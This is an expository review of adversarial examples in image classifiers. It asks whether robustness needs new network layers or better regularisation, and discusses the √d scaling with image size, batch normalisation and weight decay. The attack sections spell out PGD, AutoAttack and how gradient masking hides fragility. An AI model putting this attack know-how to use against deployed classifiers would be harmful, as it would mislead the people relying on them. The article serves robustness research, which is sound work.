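# Architecture or regularisation: are new building blocks needed for adversarially robust neural networks?

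## What is the disagreement about?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Since 2013 researchers have known that someone can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer by deliberately changing a picture in a way too small for a person to notice. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because the effects of changing thousands of pixels at random mostly cancel out, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. Researchers agree that this happens, but disagree about whether the weakness lies in the layers from which engineers build networks or in the way they train them.

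On one view, the layers are at fault. Engineers build networks from a small set of parts: convolutions and other weighted sums, activation functions, pooling layers that merge neighbouring values, normalisation layers that rescale them, and attention layers. If these parts amplify small input changes by design, training can at best suppress the amplification, and a lasting fix needs different parts. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) argued that standard networks become easier to attack as images get larger and that fixing this would require new modules, although they doubted that tweaks to the architecture would be enough. This view is also attractive in practice, because a layer that cannot amplify a change protects every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

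On the other view, ordinary layers can express robust classifiers, but networks are fragile because standard training rewards only accuracy on unmodified pictures. The remedy is regularisation, a change to the training objective or procedure that constrains the learned function without changing the layers. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) answered the claim about image size by reporting that the effect disappears when an old penalty on the weights replaces a popular normalisation layer. If they are right, new building blocks are unnecessary, and researchers should work on better training objectives instead.

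### Attacks and how to score them

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples in a way that fits most of the experiments in this debate. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly classifies a picture x as c. Another valid picture z is an adversarial example if the classifier predicts something other than c for z and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Which changes ε allows depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

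The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale these values to between 0 and 1. The budget is then about 0.031, which is 8 steps on the original scale, so a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, and the attacker can change all of them at once. The largest such change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 120 to 160, exceeds the ℓ∞ budget, even though the ℓ2 length of that change is only 0.16.

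Papers state the budget in different units, which causes confusion. Some write the same budget as 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and others as 0.031, on a scale of 0 to 1. Galloway and colleagues use 0.03, but on images rescaled to unit variance. CIFAR-10 values then run from −2 to 2, so their budget is only about a quarter of the usual one.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that the robust error is exactly the ordinary error plus a boundary error, the share of pictures that the model gets right but that lie within the budget ε of a point where its answer flips. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. The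 measured figure depends on the attack used and may be too high, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which a proof rules out any successful change within the budget, may instead be too low.

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the picture, where the loss is the number that training tries to make small. In the ℓ∞ version each step is

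$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y the true label and α the step size. Each step moves every colour value by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π brings any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. With steps of 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale, a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. Taking more steps can make the attack stronger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy whose robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

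PGD can also fail badly. Croce and Hein attribute this to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Multiplying all of a network's raw class scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. They found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD achieved little against it. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate measurement of its robustness.

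Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss built from ratios of score differences, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also follows gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses none and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten points. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it is now the one commonly used.

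Under gradient masking, a model appears robust because its gradients carry no useful information for the attack, not because the model is stable. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that a defence relying on gradient masking exploits weaknesses in some attacks but does not remove the adversarial examples.

### Training that restrains the network

Adversarial training attacks the training pictures on the fly and trains the network on the results. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two levels:

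$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation finds the worst change δ to each picture, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the average worst-case loss low. In practice, training approximates the exact maximum with a few steps of PGD, then updates the weights as usual on the attacked pictures. By a classical theorem, such updates reduce the worst-case loss when the functions involved are smooth. Real networks do not meet that condition, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss fall steadily.

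Adversarial training counts as regularisation, although it looks more like a change of data, because the attack acts as a penalty on sensitivity. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain that when ε is small, the worst change to a picture raises the loss by about ε times the size of the input gradient. Training on an even mixture of clean and attacked pictures is therefore nearly the same as adding ε/2 times that size to the ordinary loss.

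Zhang and colleagues made the penalty explicit in a method called TRADES, and labelled its second term "regularization for robustness". In the notation now usual, with f(x) for the network's class probabilities and x′ for the attacked picture, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\right).$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean picture. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. It doesn't depend on the label, so it penalises only inconsistency, and β sets the weight of that penalty. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031 and twenty steps of PGD, raising β from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and then to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then to 81.7%.

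Some of the loss in clean accuracy that comes with robustness may be unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy problem on a line where the label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that is right on every clean point can be made wrong on every point by an attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong on only half of them under attack. The example doesn't establish whether the same is true of photographs.

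### Two ordinary ingredients

Much of the argument turns on two components that predate the concern with attacks. Batch normalisation is a layer. During training it takes the value h of one unit for every example in a batch, computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of these values, and outputs

$$\tilde h = a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + b,$$

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero and the network learns a and b. After training, the layer uses stored averages for μ and σ². Engineers like it because networks train faster with it and tolerate a wider range of settings. A unit with a small σ has its differences stretched, though, including any difference that an attacker introduced.

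Weight decay is a penalty. It adds the squared size of the weights w to the loss L:

$$J(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2.$$

Each training step then shrinks every weight by a small fraction before adjusting it to fit the data. Other things being equal, smaller weights make the network's output change less when its input changes.

### Why the two routes are hard to separate

Comparisons between architectures seldom hold everything else equal. If we double the weights in a layer followed by batch normalisation, the values h, their mean and their standard deviation all double, so the output hardly changes. Weight decay on such a layer shrinks the weights without directly constraining the function the network computes. Comparing a network with and without batch normalisation therefore also compares two strengths of weight decay, even if λ is the same in both runs.

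Galloway and colleagues note that the original work on batch normalisation suggested users could reduce or switch off other regularisers without losing clean accuracy. Removing a layer also removes its regularising effects, but the rest of the training recipe is still set up for a network that has them. Galloway and colleagues call batch normalisation a confounding factor in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose test networks used it throughout. The solution Galloway and colleagues propose removes a layer and adds a penalty, so it is not a pure example of either position.

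Whether a method counts as architecture or regularisation is often a matter of taste. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. An engineer can add a term to the loss that penalises a large stretch, or can write the layer so that it divides W by this factor. Most people would call the first regularisation and the second architecture, yet the two trained networks may compute the same function. However, only the second method guarantees that the constant won't be large.

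The results of adversarial training also depend on the architecture. Mądry and colleagues note that, for a fixed budget, the lowest achievable worst-case loss depends entirely on the network. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks collapsed to predicting one class for every picture, although the same designs learned well from clean pictures. The best training objective can depend on the type of layers. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a study of robust training applied to networks already trained on large image collections, found that TRADES beat plain adversarial training on convolutional networks and on hybrids of convolution and attention, but roughly tied with it on purely attention-based networks. Because of such interactions, how much the architecture matters depends on the training method.

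### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To show that a building block helps or harms robustness, an experiment has to change that block and keep everything else that affects robustness the same. The training data must match, because extra images and pre-training both raise robust accuracy. Network size, measured in parameters or computation, must also match, since Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks fit adversarial images better. If a new layer also adds parameters, either its design or the added size could explain any gain.

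The training recipe covers the objective, the learning rate, weight decay, data augmentation, the attack used during training and the easily overlooked choice of when to stop. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve clean accuracy while severely damaging robustness, so two networks stopped at different points may differ for that reason alone. Galloway and colleagues chose the VGG family of convolutional networks for many of their tests because its designers had developed it without batch normalisation. Later networks such as ResNet were designed around that layer, so removing it changes more than one thing.

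Identical settings can still favour one design. A learning rate that suits one network can work badly for another, and the established design has usually had years of tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* criticises earlier benchmarks for using one set of training settings for every network, and tunes each of its 1,440 configurations separately. But it gives each configuration the same computing budget rather than the same number of trials, so slow networks get fewer trials, which it acknowledges in its limitations section. Equal tuning effort is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet, and researchers who introduce a new layer have little incentive to meet it.

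The final condition is that every network faces an attack with the same norm, budget and strength. A new layer can change the quality of the gradients as well as the stability of the model, and results from PGD alone do not separate the two effects. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. A network's design can mask gradients even if nobody intended it to. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five symptoms of masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, a larger budget does not increase the number of successes, and an unlimited budget still leaves some pictures correctly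 classified.

A comparison that passes all of these checks can still mislead if it reports only one robust accuracy per network. The TRADES figures above come from a single architecture, yet their robust accuracy varies by 24 points depending on β. A better comparison would use each architecture's whole curve of clean against robust accuracy, or at least compare the architectures at the same clean accuracy.

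## Why might standard layers make larger images easier to attack?

In 2018, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argued that a network built from standard layers and started from standard random weights becomes easier to attack as its images get larger, and that rearranging the layers makes almost no difference. They first linked the damage from an attack to the size of the input gradient, then calculated how large that gradient must be before training begins.

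### From a small change to a rise in the loss

Let g be the input gradient at a picture x, so that $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss L with respect to the i-th colour value. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can set each $\delta_i$ separately to anything between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε times the sign of $g_i$. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the $g_i$, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker does best to move straight along the gradient, and the rise is ε times its ordinary length. In general,

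$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the attacker's norm. If the gradient has three entries, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035.

The formula is exact only for vanishingly small changes, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it on larger ones. They trained convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalty, each at many strengths, and attacked them using PGD with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Networks with the same average gradient norm were almost equally vulnerable, whichever method had produced them. This suggests that the gradient accounts for most of the vulnerability at that budget, though it is only about a sixth of the usual 8/255. In a later experiment,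 they found that gradients at the test images were on average half as large as those in the surrounding region, so the formula tends to understate what an iterative attack can do.

### One neuron with many inputs

Now suppose the whole network is a single neuron that adds up d colour values with weights $w_i$, and treat its output as the loss. Engineers start training from random weights and usually give them a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. A sum of d terms of that size with random signs comes to about 1, and the signal passes through without growing or fading. The attacker's terms all have the same sign, however, and they add up to

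$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| \;\approx\; \varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072. One of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for photographs, has d = 150,528. That is 49 times as large, so the predicted damage is 7 times as large. With inputs rescaled to unit variance, the neuron's output is typically about 1. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.03 can shift that output by about 1.7 on the small picture and 11.6 on the large one. Random changes of the same size shift it by about 0.03 in both cases.

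Damage would stop growing with d if the weights had size 1/d. But with random weights that small, the output would shrink as images grew, and in a deep network the signal would shrink towards zero from layer to layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the scaling that makes deep networks trainable is incompatible with small gradients. They credit the basic idea to Goodfellow and colleagues, who used a linear model to predict growth in proportion to d but did not account for the weights getting smaller.

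### Why the shape of the network drops out

The theorems extend this to deep networks made of fully connected layers, convolutions or both, with ReLU activations, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. They rest on these assumptions:

- The weights follow He initialisation, meaning that they have mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron.
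- Weights in different layers are independent, and any two weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Each ReLU is active half of the time, whatever the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no route through the network passes through the same layer twice.

In the proof, the derivative of a class score with respect to one colour value is a sum over all the active routes from that value to the score, where each route contributes the product of its weights. When this sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the cross-terms between different routes vanish, because any two routes separate at some point, where they use two uncorrelated weights with mean zero. Only the squared term for each route remains. Every neuron on the route contributes a factor of 1/n to this term, which is the variance of the weight, 2/n, multiplied by the probability that the ReLU is active, ½.

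In a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, 100 × 50 = 5,000 routes lead from one colour value to a given score. Each contributes 1/(3,072 × 100 × 50), so the total is 1/3,072. Doubling the width of a hidden layer doubles the number of routes but halves what each contributes, so the total stays the same. Adding a hidden layer leaves it unchanged for the same reason.

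For convolutions, where the routes are harder to count, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a random walk. The walk starts at the class score and moves backwards through the network, with each of a neuron's n inputs equally likely to be the next step. The probability of a particular route is the product of the 1/n factors along it, which equals that route's contribution to the squared derivative. The walk must end at a colour value, so the contributions over all d values sum to 1. If the network treats all positions alike, as convolutional networks do except near the edges of the image, each value's share is 1/d.

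A typical derivative is therefore 1/√d, as for the single neuron. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the scores, so it scales in the same way, and the damage from an ℓ∞ attack is again proportional to ε√d. Depth, width and filter size do not affect this scaling, so the factor of 7 between 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 pixels applies to every network in the family.

For ℓ2 attacks, the predicted effect of image size depends on how the attack budget is set. The ℓ2 length of a score's gradient does not grow with d, so with a fixed ℓ2 budget the same theorem predicts no effect of image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead let the budget grow as √d, so that the permitted change per colour value stays the same, and damage then grows as √d. They defend this choice as keeping the ratio of image to perturbation constant, which is reasonable if we care about what a viewer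 can see.

The loss can also rise without changing the prediction, for example when the class scores are rescaled. Later proofs for random networks dealt with the prediction itself. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed that following the gradient over a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d usually flips the output, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) removed that restriction for networks of constant depth whose layer widths are polynomially related, and attributed the effect to such networks being close to linear around a given input. These distances agree with the √d rule. When colour values keep the same scale, ‖x‖ grows as √d, so the ℓ2 distance to a wrong answer stays roughly constant, while the ℓ2 size of a fixed change per value grows as √d.

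The theorems do not cover residual networks, such as ResNet. These networks have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output with a fixed weight, whereas the theorems assume random weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expected their analysis to carry over to residual networks but did not prove it. Average pooling also breaks the assumption, and they proved that it shrinks the gradients.

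*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) covers skip connections and pooling in the limit of infinitely wide layers. It proves that the nearest input the network classifies differently is unlikely to be much closer than 1/√d times the norm of the original input, where d is the input dimension. This limits how fragile a random network can be, so it does not by itself show that residual networks are as fragile as the others. The paper's experiments provide some of that evidence. For each input dimension, De Palma and colleagues attacked 200 random residual networks at 10 random points each, and the relative distance fell as 1/√d.

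### Does the effect survive training?

Networks are trained before they are used, and the assumptions about the weights fail once training starts. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the √d rule still holds after training.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. They trained a separate convolutional network for each image size and each strength of PGD training. They gave all the networks the same number of parameters and spread out the filters on larger images so that each covered a similar part of the scene. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. With little or no PGD training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images grew linearly with √d, as the theorems predict for the start of training, and vulnerability grew with it.

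Enlarging an image by copying each pixel into a block adds no information. A network could average each block back into one pixel and then apply the classifier for small images. If an attack changes each value by at most ε, the averages also change by at most ε, so the combined network would be exactly as robust as the small one. An ordinary convolution with equal weights can do this averaging, so standard layers allow the solution, but standard training did not produce it.

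Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence on √d and eventually removed it. Clean accuracy barely changed until the dependence was nearly gone, then began to fall at a training budget of about 0.0005 in the paper's normalised units, or 0.0001 on the 0–1 pixel scale. Around that budget, the networks for all four image sizes achieved similar combinations of accuracy and vulnerability, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels.

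These budgets are tiny. Even the test attack in this experiment changed each colour value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step on the 0–255 scale and too small for an ordinary image file to store. Such small changes suit a test of a first-order theory, but they do not show whether training at 8/255 would remove the dependence with so little loss of accuracy.

Real photographs contain more information at higher resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a 12-class set of about 80,000 images with 256 pixels a side, and compared these with shrunken copies. Vulnerability depended on size in much the same way as before. But PGD training now achieved clearly better combinations of accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the small ones, so shrinking the input first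 would have been a worse defence.

After about 50 passes through the enlarged CIFAR-10 data, the gradient norms on the training images fell steadily and stopped depending on image size, even without PGD training. On the test images they rose and scaled with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training examples a network tends to return to the gradients it started with. If so, the starting weights matter long after training begins, although training can overcome their influence where there is data. Other researchers had attributed the poor generalisation of robust training to too little data, and this experiment can't rule that out. The networks also contained batch normalisation, which the theorems do not cover and which Galloway and colleagues later identified as a confounder.

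De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained weights more directly, using one residual design on two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training hardly changed the distance to the nearest adversarial example for MNIST, but cut it by about a factor of three for CIFAR-10, making the network modestly more fragile on photographs. They trained at only one image size per dataset, so this does not test whether the dependence on size survives training.

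### New modules or new ideas?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues draw conclusions from this that are hard to reconcile. They write in their introduction that current networks have too much freedom in their gradients, and that regularisation can partly offset this, but that in the long run networks may need more built-in knowledge about the data. Because the result holds across common architectures, they infer that building in that knowledge "would require new network modules".

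Their conclusion is more doubtful. They note that regularisation beyond a certain strength quickly reduces accuracy, while many adversarial examples are still invisible to people, and that gradients remain much larger on test images than on training images. They write that perhaps only architectural constraints tailored to the gradients can help, but in the next sentence they hypothesise that tweaks to the architecture may not be enough and that the problem needs "genuinely new ideas". The two passages are compatible if a tweak means a rearrangement of existing layers and a module means something outside the family of networks the theorem covers, though they do not spell this out.

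The theorems show that, for the layers they cover, no choice of depth, width or filter size removes the dependence on image size at the start of training. This is a narrower claim than either passage makes, and it doesn't imply that trained networks made of these layers have to be fragile. The experiment with enlarged images is evidence that they don't, at least for very small attacks. The argument for new modules then depends on the loss of accuracy and the gap between training and test gradients. A better training objective or more data might also help with both.

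### Is the data to blame?

A rival explanation leaves the network out altogether. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that for some kinds of data every classifier has adversarial examples, whatever its layers and however it was trained. Their simplest case puts the data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the surface. A random example of that class is then either misclassified already or within ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

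$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\right),$$

where V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. The reason is geometric. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that covers half of it. For an evenly spread class (V = 1) in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one example in seven million is safe from a move of length 0.1. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

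Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that photographs do not meet these conditions. If they did, neither new layers nor better regularisation could help much. But neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and their distribution gets more concentrated as resolution rises. V may then grow fast enough to cancel the exponential, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

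Shafahi and colleagues agree that higher resolution alone is harmless. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block, much as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with CIFAR-10, and also found that normally trained classifiers became easier to fool. But they proved that enlarging the images does not worsen the limits on the best possible classifier. To defeat every classifier on the enlarged digits, an ℓ2 attack must be exactly b times as long, and the images themselves are also b times as long. Shafahi and colleagues blamed the extra fragility on "the weakness of the training process". With adversarial training, doubling the width of the image doubled the budget an attacker needed, as the theorem predicts. The two groups used different methods, but both results on enlarged images favour better training over new layers.

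They differ over what makes one dataset harder than another. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The √d rule predicts nearly equal damage because d is nearly the same for both, so something about the images other than their size must also matter. Shafahi and colleagues propose that complex image classes are more spread out and so closer to the conditions of their theorems.

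*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that an account based on geometry alone clarifies why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a single step along the gradient so often finds one. The account based on large gradients in nearly linear networks does explain why such a step so often works.

### Photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues ran the most extensive test of image size so far in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026). They shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to attribute to one of ten image generators. On each set, at each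 size, they trained each of four architectures with no defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with denoising, and with adversarial training. This gave 192 networks, each trained and attacked at a single resolution.

They first checked whether the geometric theorems apply by estimating, for each class, the volume of a box that contains all its images, at sizes from 32 to 96 pixels. The volumes shrank at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grew. With the measured values, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is negative and so gives no information. The estimate required expanding each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, rotating, cropping and other alterations, which they treat as a numerical device rather than a faithful sample of the class. Still, the direction of the result is clear enough, and it supports the objection that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had raised.

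They then measured the mean squared change per colour value that an ℓ2 version of PGD needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on food images and more than 20 on AI-generated images. Attacks aimed at one particular wrong class also became easier.

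An image 400 pixels on each side has 39 times as many values as one with 64 pixels on each side. If damage grows as √d, where d is the number of values, the tolerable change per value shrinks as 1/√d and its square as 1/d. The √d rule therefore predicts that the required squared change should fall by a factor of 39 between the two sizes, provided the margins between class scores stay the same. For comparison, the table gives the factors calculated from the measurements of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

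| Architecture | Food, standard training | Food, adversarial training | AI-generated images, standard training | AI-generated images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 6 | 132 | 235 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| EfficientNetV2-Small | 14 | 13 | 8 | 23 |
| CLIP encoder with a small classifier | 7 | 5 | 26 | 26 |

Larger images were easier to attack in every case, including for ResNet-50, which the original theorems do not cover. But the factors range from 5 to 342 and vary with both architecture and task, so a rule based only on d does not describe these trained networks well. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest where classification relies on weak cues, as it probably does in telling one image generator from another.

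Adversarial training did not remove the dependence on resolution either. It made the networks harder to attack at a given resolution in nearly every case, but it flattened the trend only modestly on food images and made it steeper for three of the four architectures on AI-generated images. This is much less encouraging for regularisation than the result on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, where the extra pixels added no information and could be averaged away without loss. Fine detail in real photographs helps accuracy, so a network that became insensitive to it would be less accurate. Unlike the usual method, the adversarial training here stopped each attack as soon as the image was misclassified and set no effective limit on the size of the change.

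The scaling of starting weights with image size can't explain why the CLIP networks became easier to attack as images got larger. CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text, and its image encoder resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues froze the encoder's weights and trained only the small classifier on top, so the encoder had the same number of inputs and the same weights at all four resolutions. A likelier explanation is that an attacker on a 64-pixel picture controls far fewer values, and the encoder's resizing spreads each change over a patch, so the attacker can't produce the fine patterns to which the encoder is most sensitive.

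Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the architecture of neural networks. Their design could not separate these explanations, because shrinking a photograph removes detail as well as dimensions, and clean accuracy was typically lower at the smaller sizes. All four architectures were also pretrained on large image collections, so none started from the random weights that the √d theorems describe.

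## Can weight decay remove the effect of image size?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived their √d rule for networks at the start of training. Galloway and colleagues argued in 2019 that the rule still held after training because the networks contained batch normalisation. They tested this on MNIST digits by removing batch normalisation and adding weight decay.

Galloway and colleagues wrongly describe the theorems as an analysis of batch-normalised networks. The theorems leave out batch normalisation, so the √d growth at the start of training doesn't depend on it. The dispute is about what happens during training.

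### How weight decay sets the margin

Take a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. It computes a score and predicts the class that matches its sign. The score equals the length of the weight vector multiplied by the signed distance ρ(x) from the picture to the classification boundary:

$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b = \|w\|\,\rho(x).$$

Training minimises the average of the loss

$$\log\left(1+e^{-y\,s(x)}\right) = \log\left(1+e^{-\|w\|\,y\,\rho(x)}\right).$$

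The quantity yρ(x) is the margin, which is positive when the picture lies on the correct side of the boundary. The loss depends on the margin multiplied by the weight norm ‖w‖. Consider a correctly classified picture at distance 0.5 from the boundary. If ‖w‖ = 20, its score is 10 and its loss is about 0.00005, so moving the boundary further away barely reduces the loss. If ‖w‖ = 1, its loss is 0.47, and a wider margin would still reduce it noticeably. When the weights are large, only misclassified pictures and those very close to the boundary affect its position, whereas all pictures do when the weights are small. Weight decay keeps the norm down and so pushes training towards wider margins. Galloway and colleagues write the penalty as λ‖w‖, without the usual square, but a larger λ shortens w in either case.

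*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) had already made this argument and extended it to small neural networks. In these networks the scale varies with the input, but penalising each layer's weights controls all the scales at once. The paper concludes that strong weight decay acts as a simple form of adversarial training.

If we enlarge pictures by copying each pixel into a block of b × b pixels, every distance between them grows by a factor of b. With the same ‖w‖, scores also grow by a factor of b, so the loss flattens out at a margin that is smaller relative to the distances between pictures. Galloway and colleagues therefore increase λ with the number of pixels.

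For a linear classifier, we can work out how large the increase should be. If each copy of a pixel gets 1/b² of the original weight, the scores stay the same, and so does the sum of the absolute weights, which determines the damage from an ℓ∞ attack. The sum of the squared weights, however, falls by a factor of b². Multiplying λ by b² therefore restores the original balance between loss and penalty, and the best classifier for the large pictures is exactly as robust as the best one for the small pictures. The values Galloway and colleagues used fit this rule well. They set λ to 0.01 for pictures 56 pixels wide, 0.0225 for 84 pixels and 0.05 for 112 pixels. Scaling up from 0.01 in proportion to the number of pixels would give 0.0225 and 0.04 for the two larger sizes.

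Without weight decay, training may not find this solution. The copies of a pixel always have equal values, so each training step changes their weights by the same amount, and any random initial differences between those weights remain. On clean pictures the differences cancel out within each block, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies separately. Weight decay shrinks these differences. Galloway and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 and roughly 23,000 training steps. With these settings, λ = 0.01 reduces the differences to about a tenth of their original size, and λ = 0.05 makes them negligible.

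Enlarging the images also speeds up training, even without batch normalisation. The b² weights of a block move together, so each step changes the score b² times as much. At the same learning rate, a model for larger images is in effect trained for longer.

### The experiments on enlarged digits

Galloway and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112 by copying pixels. They first trained a single linear layer for 50 passes through the data and attacked it with one step along the sign of the gradient. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on images rescaled to unit variance, which is about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, a tenth of what Mądry and colleagues allowed on MNIST.

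At width 28 and without weight decay, the linear model had 92.4% clean accuracy and 53.9% robust accuracy. Without weight decay, robust accuracy fell to 0.33 of its width-28 value at width 56, 0.10 at width 84 and 0.1 at width 112. With weight decay, it was 0.98, 0.96 and 1.00 of the same value, and clean accuracy fell by little more than 1% of its original value even at width 112. The loss under attack grew almost sixfold by width 112 without weight decay, but stayed within 6% of its starting value with it.

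The ratios close to 1 are less striking because the baseline at width 28 had no weight decay. By the proportional rule it should have had λ = 0.0025, which might have made it more robust too. Galloway and colleagues chose λ large enough to cancel the effect of enlargement and showed that this reduces clean accuracy only slightly. For a linear model on copied pixels, the calculation above is a separate reason to expect that a comparison with a matched baseline would also show no effect of size.

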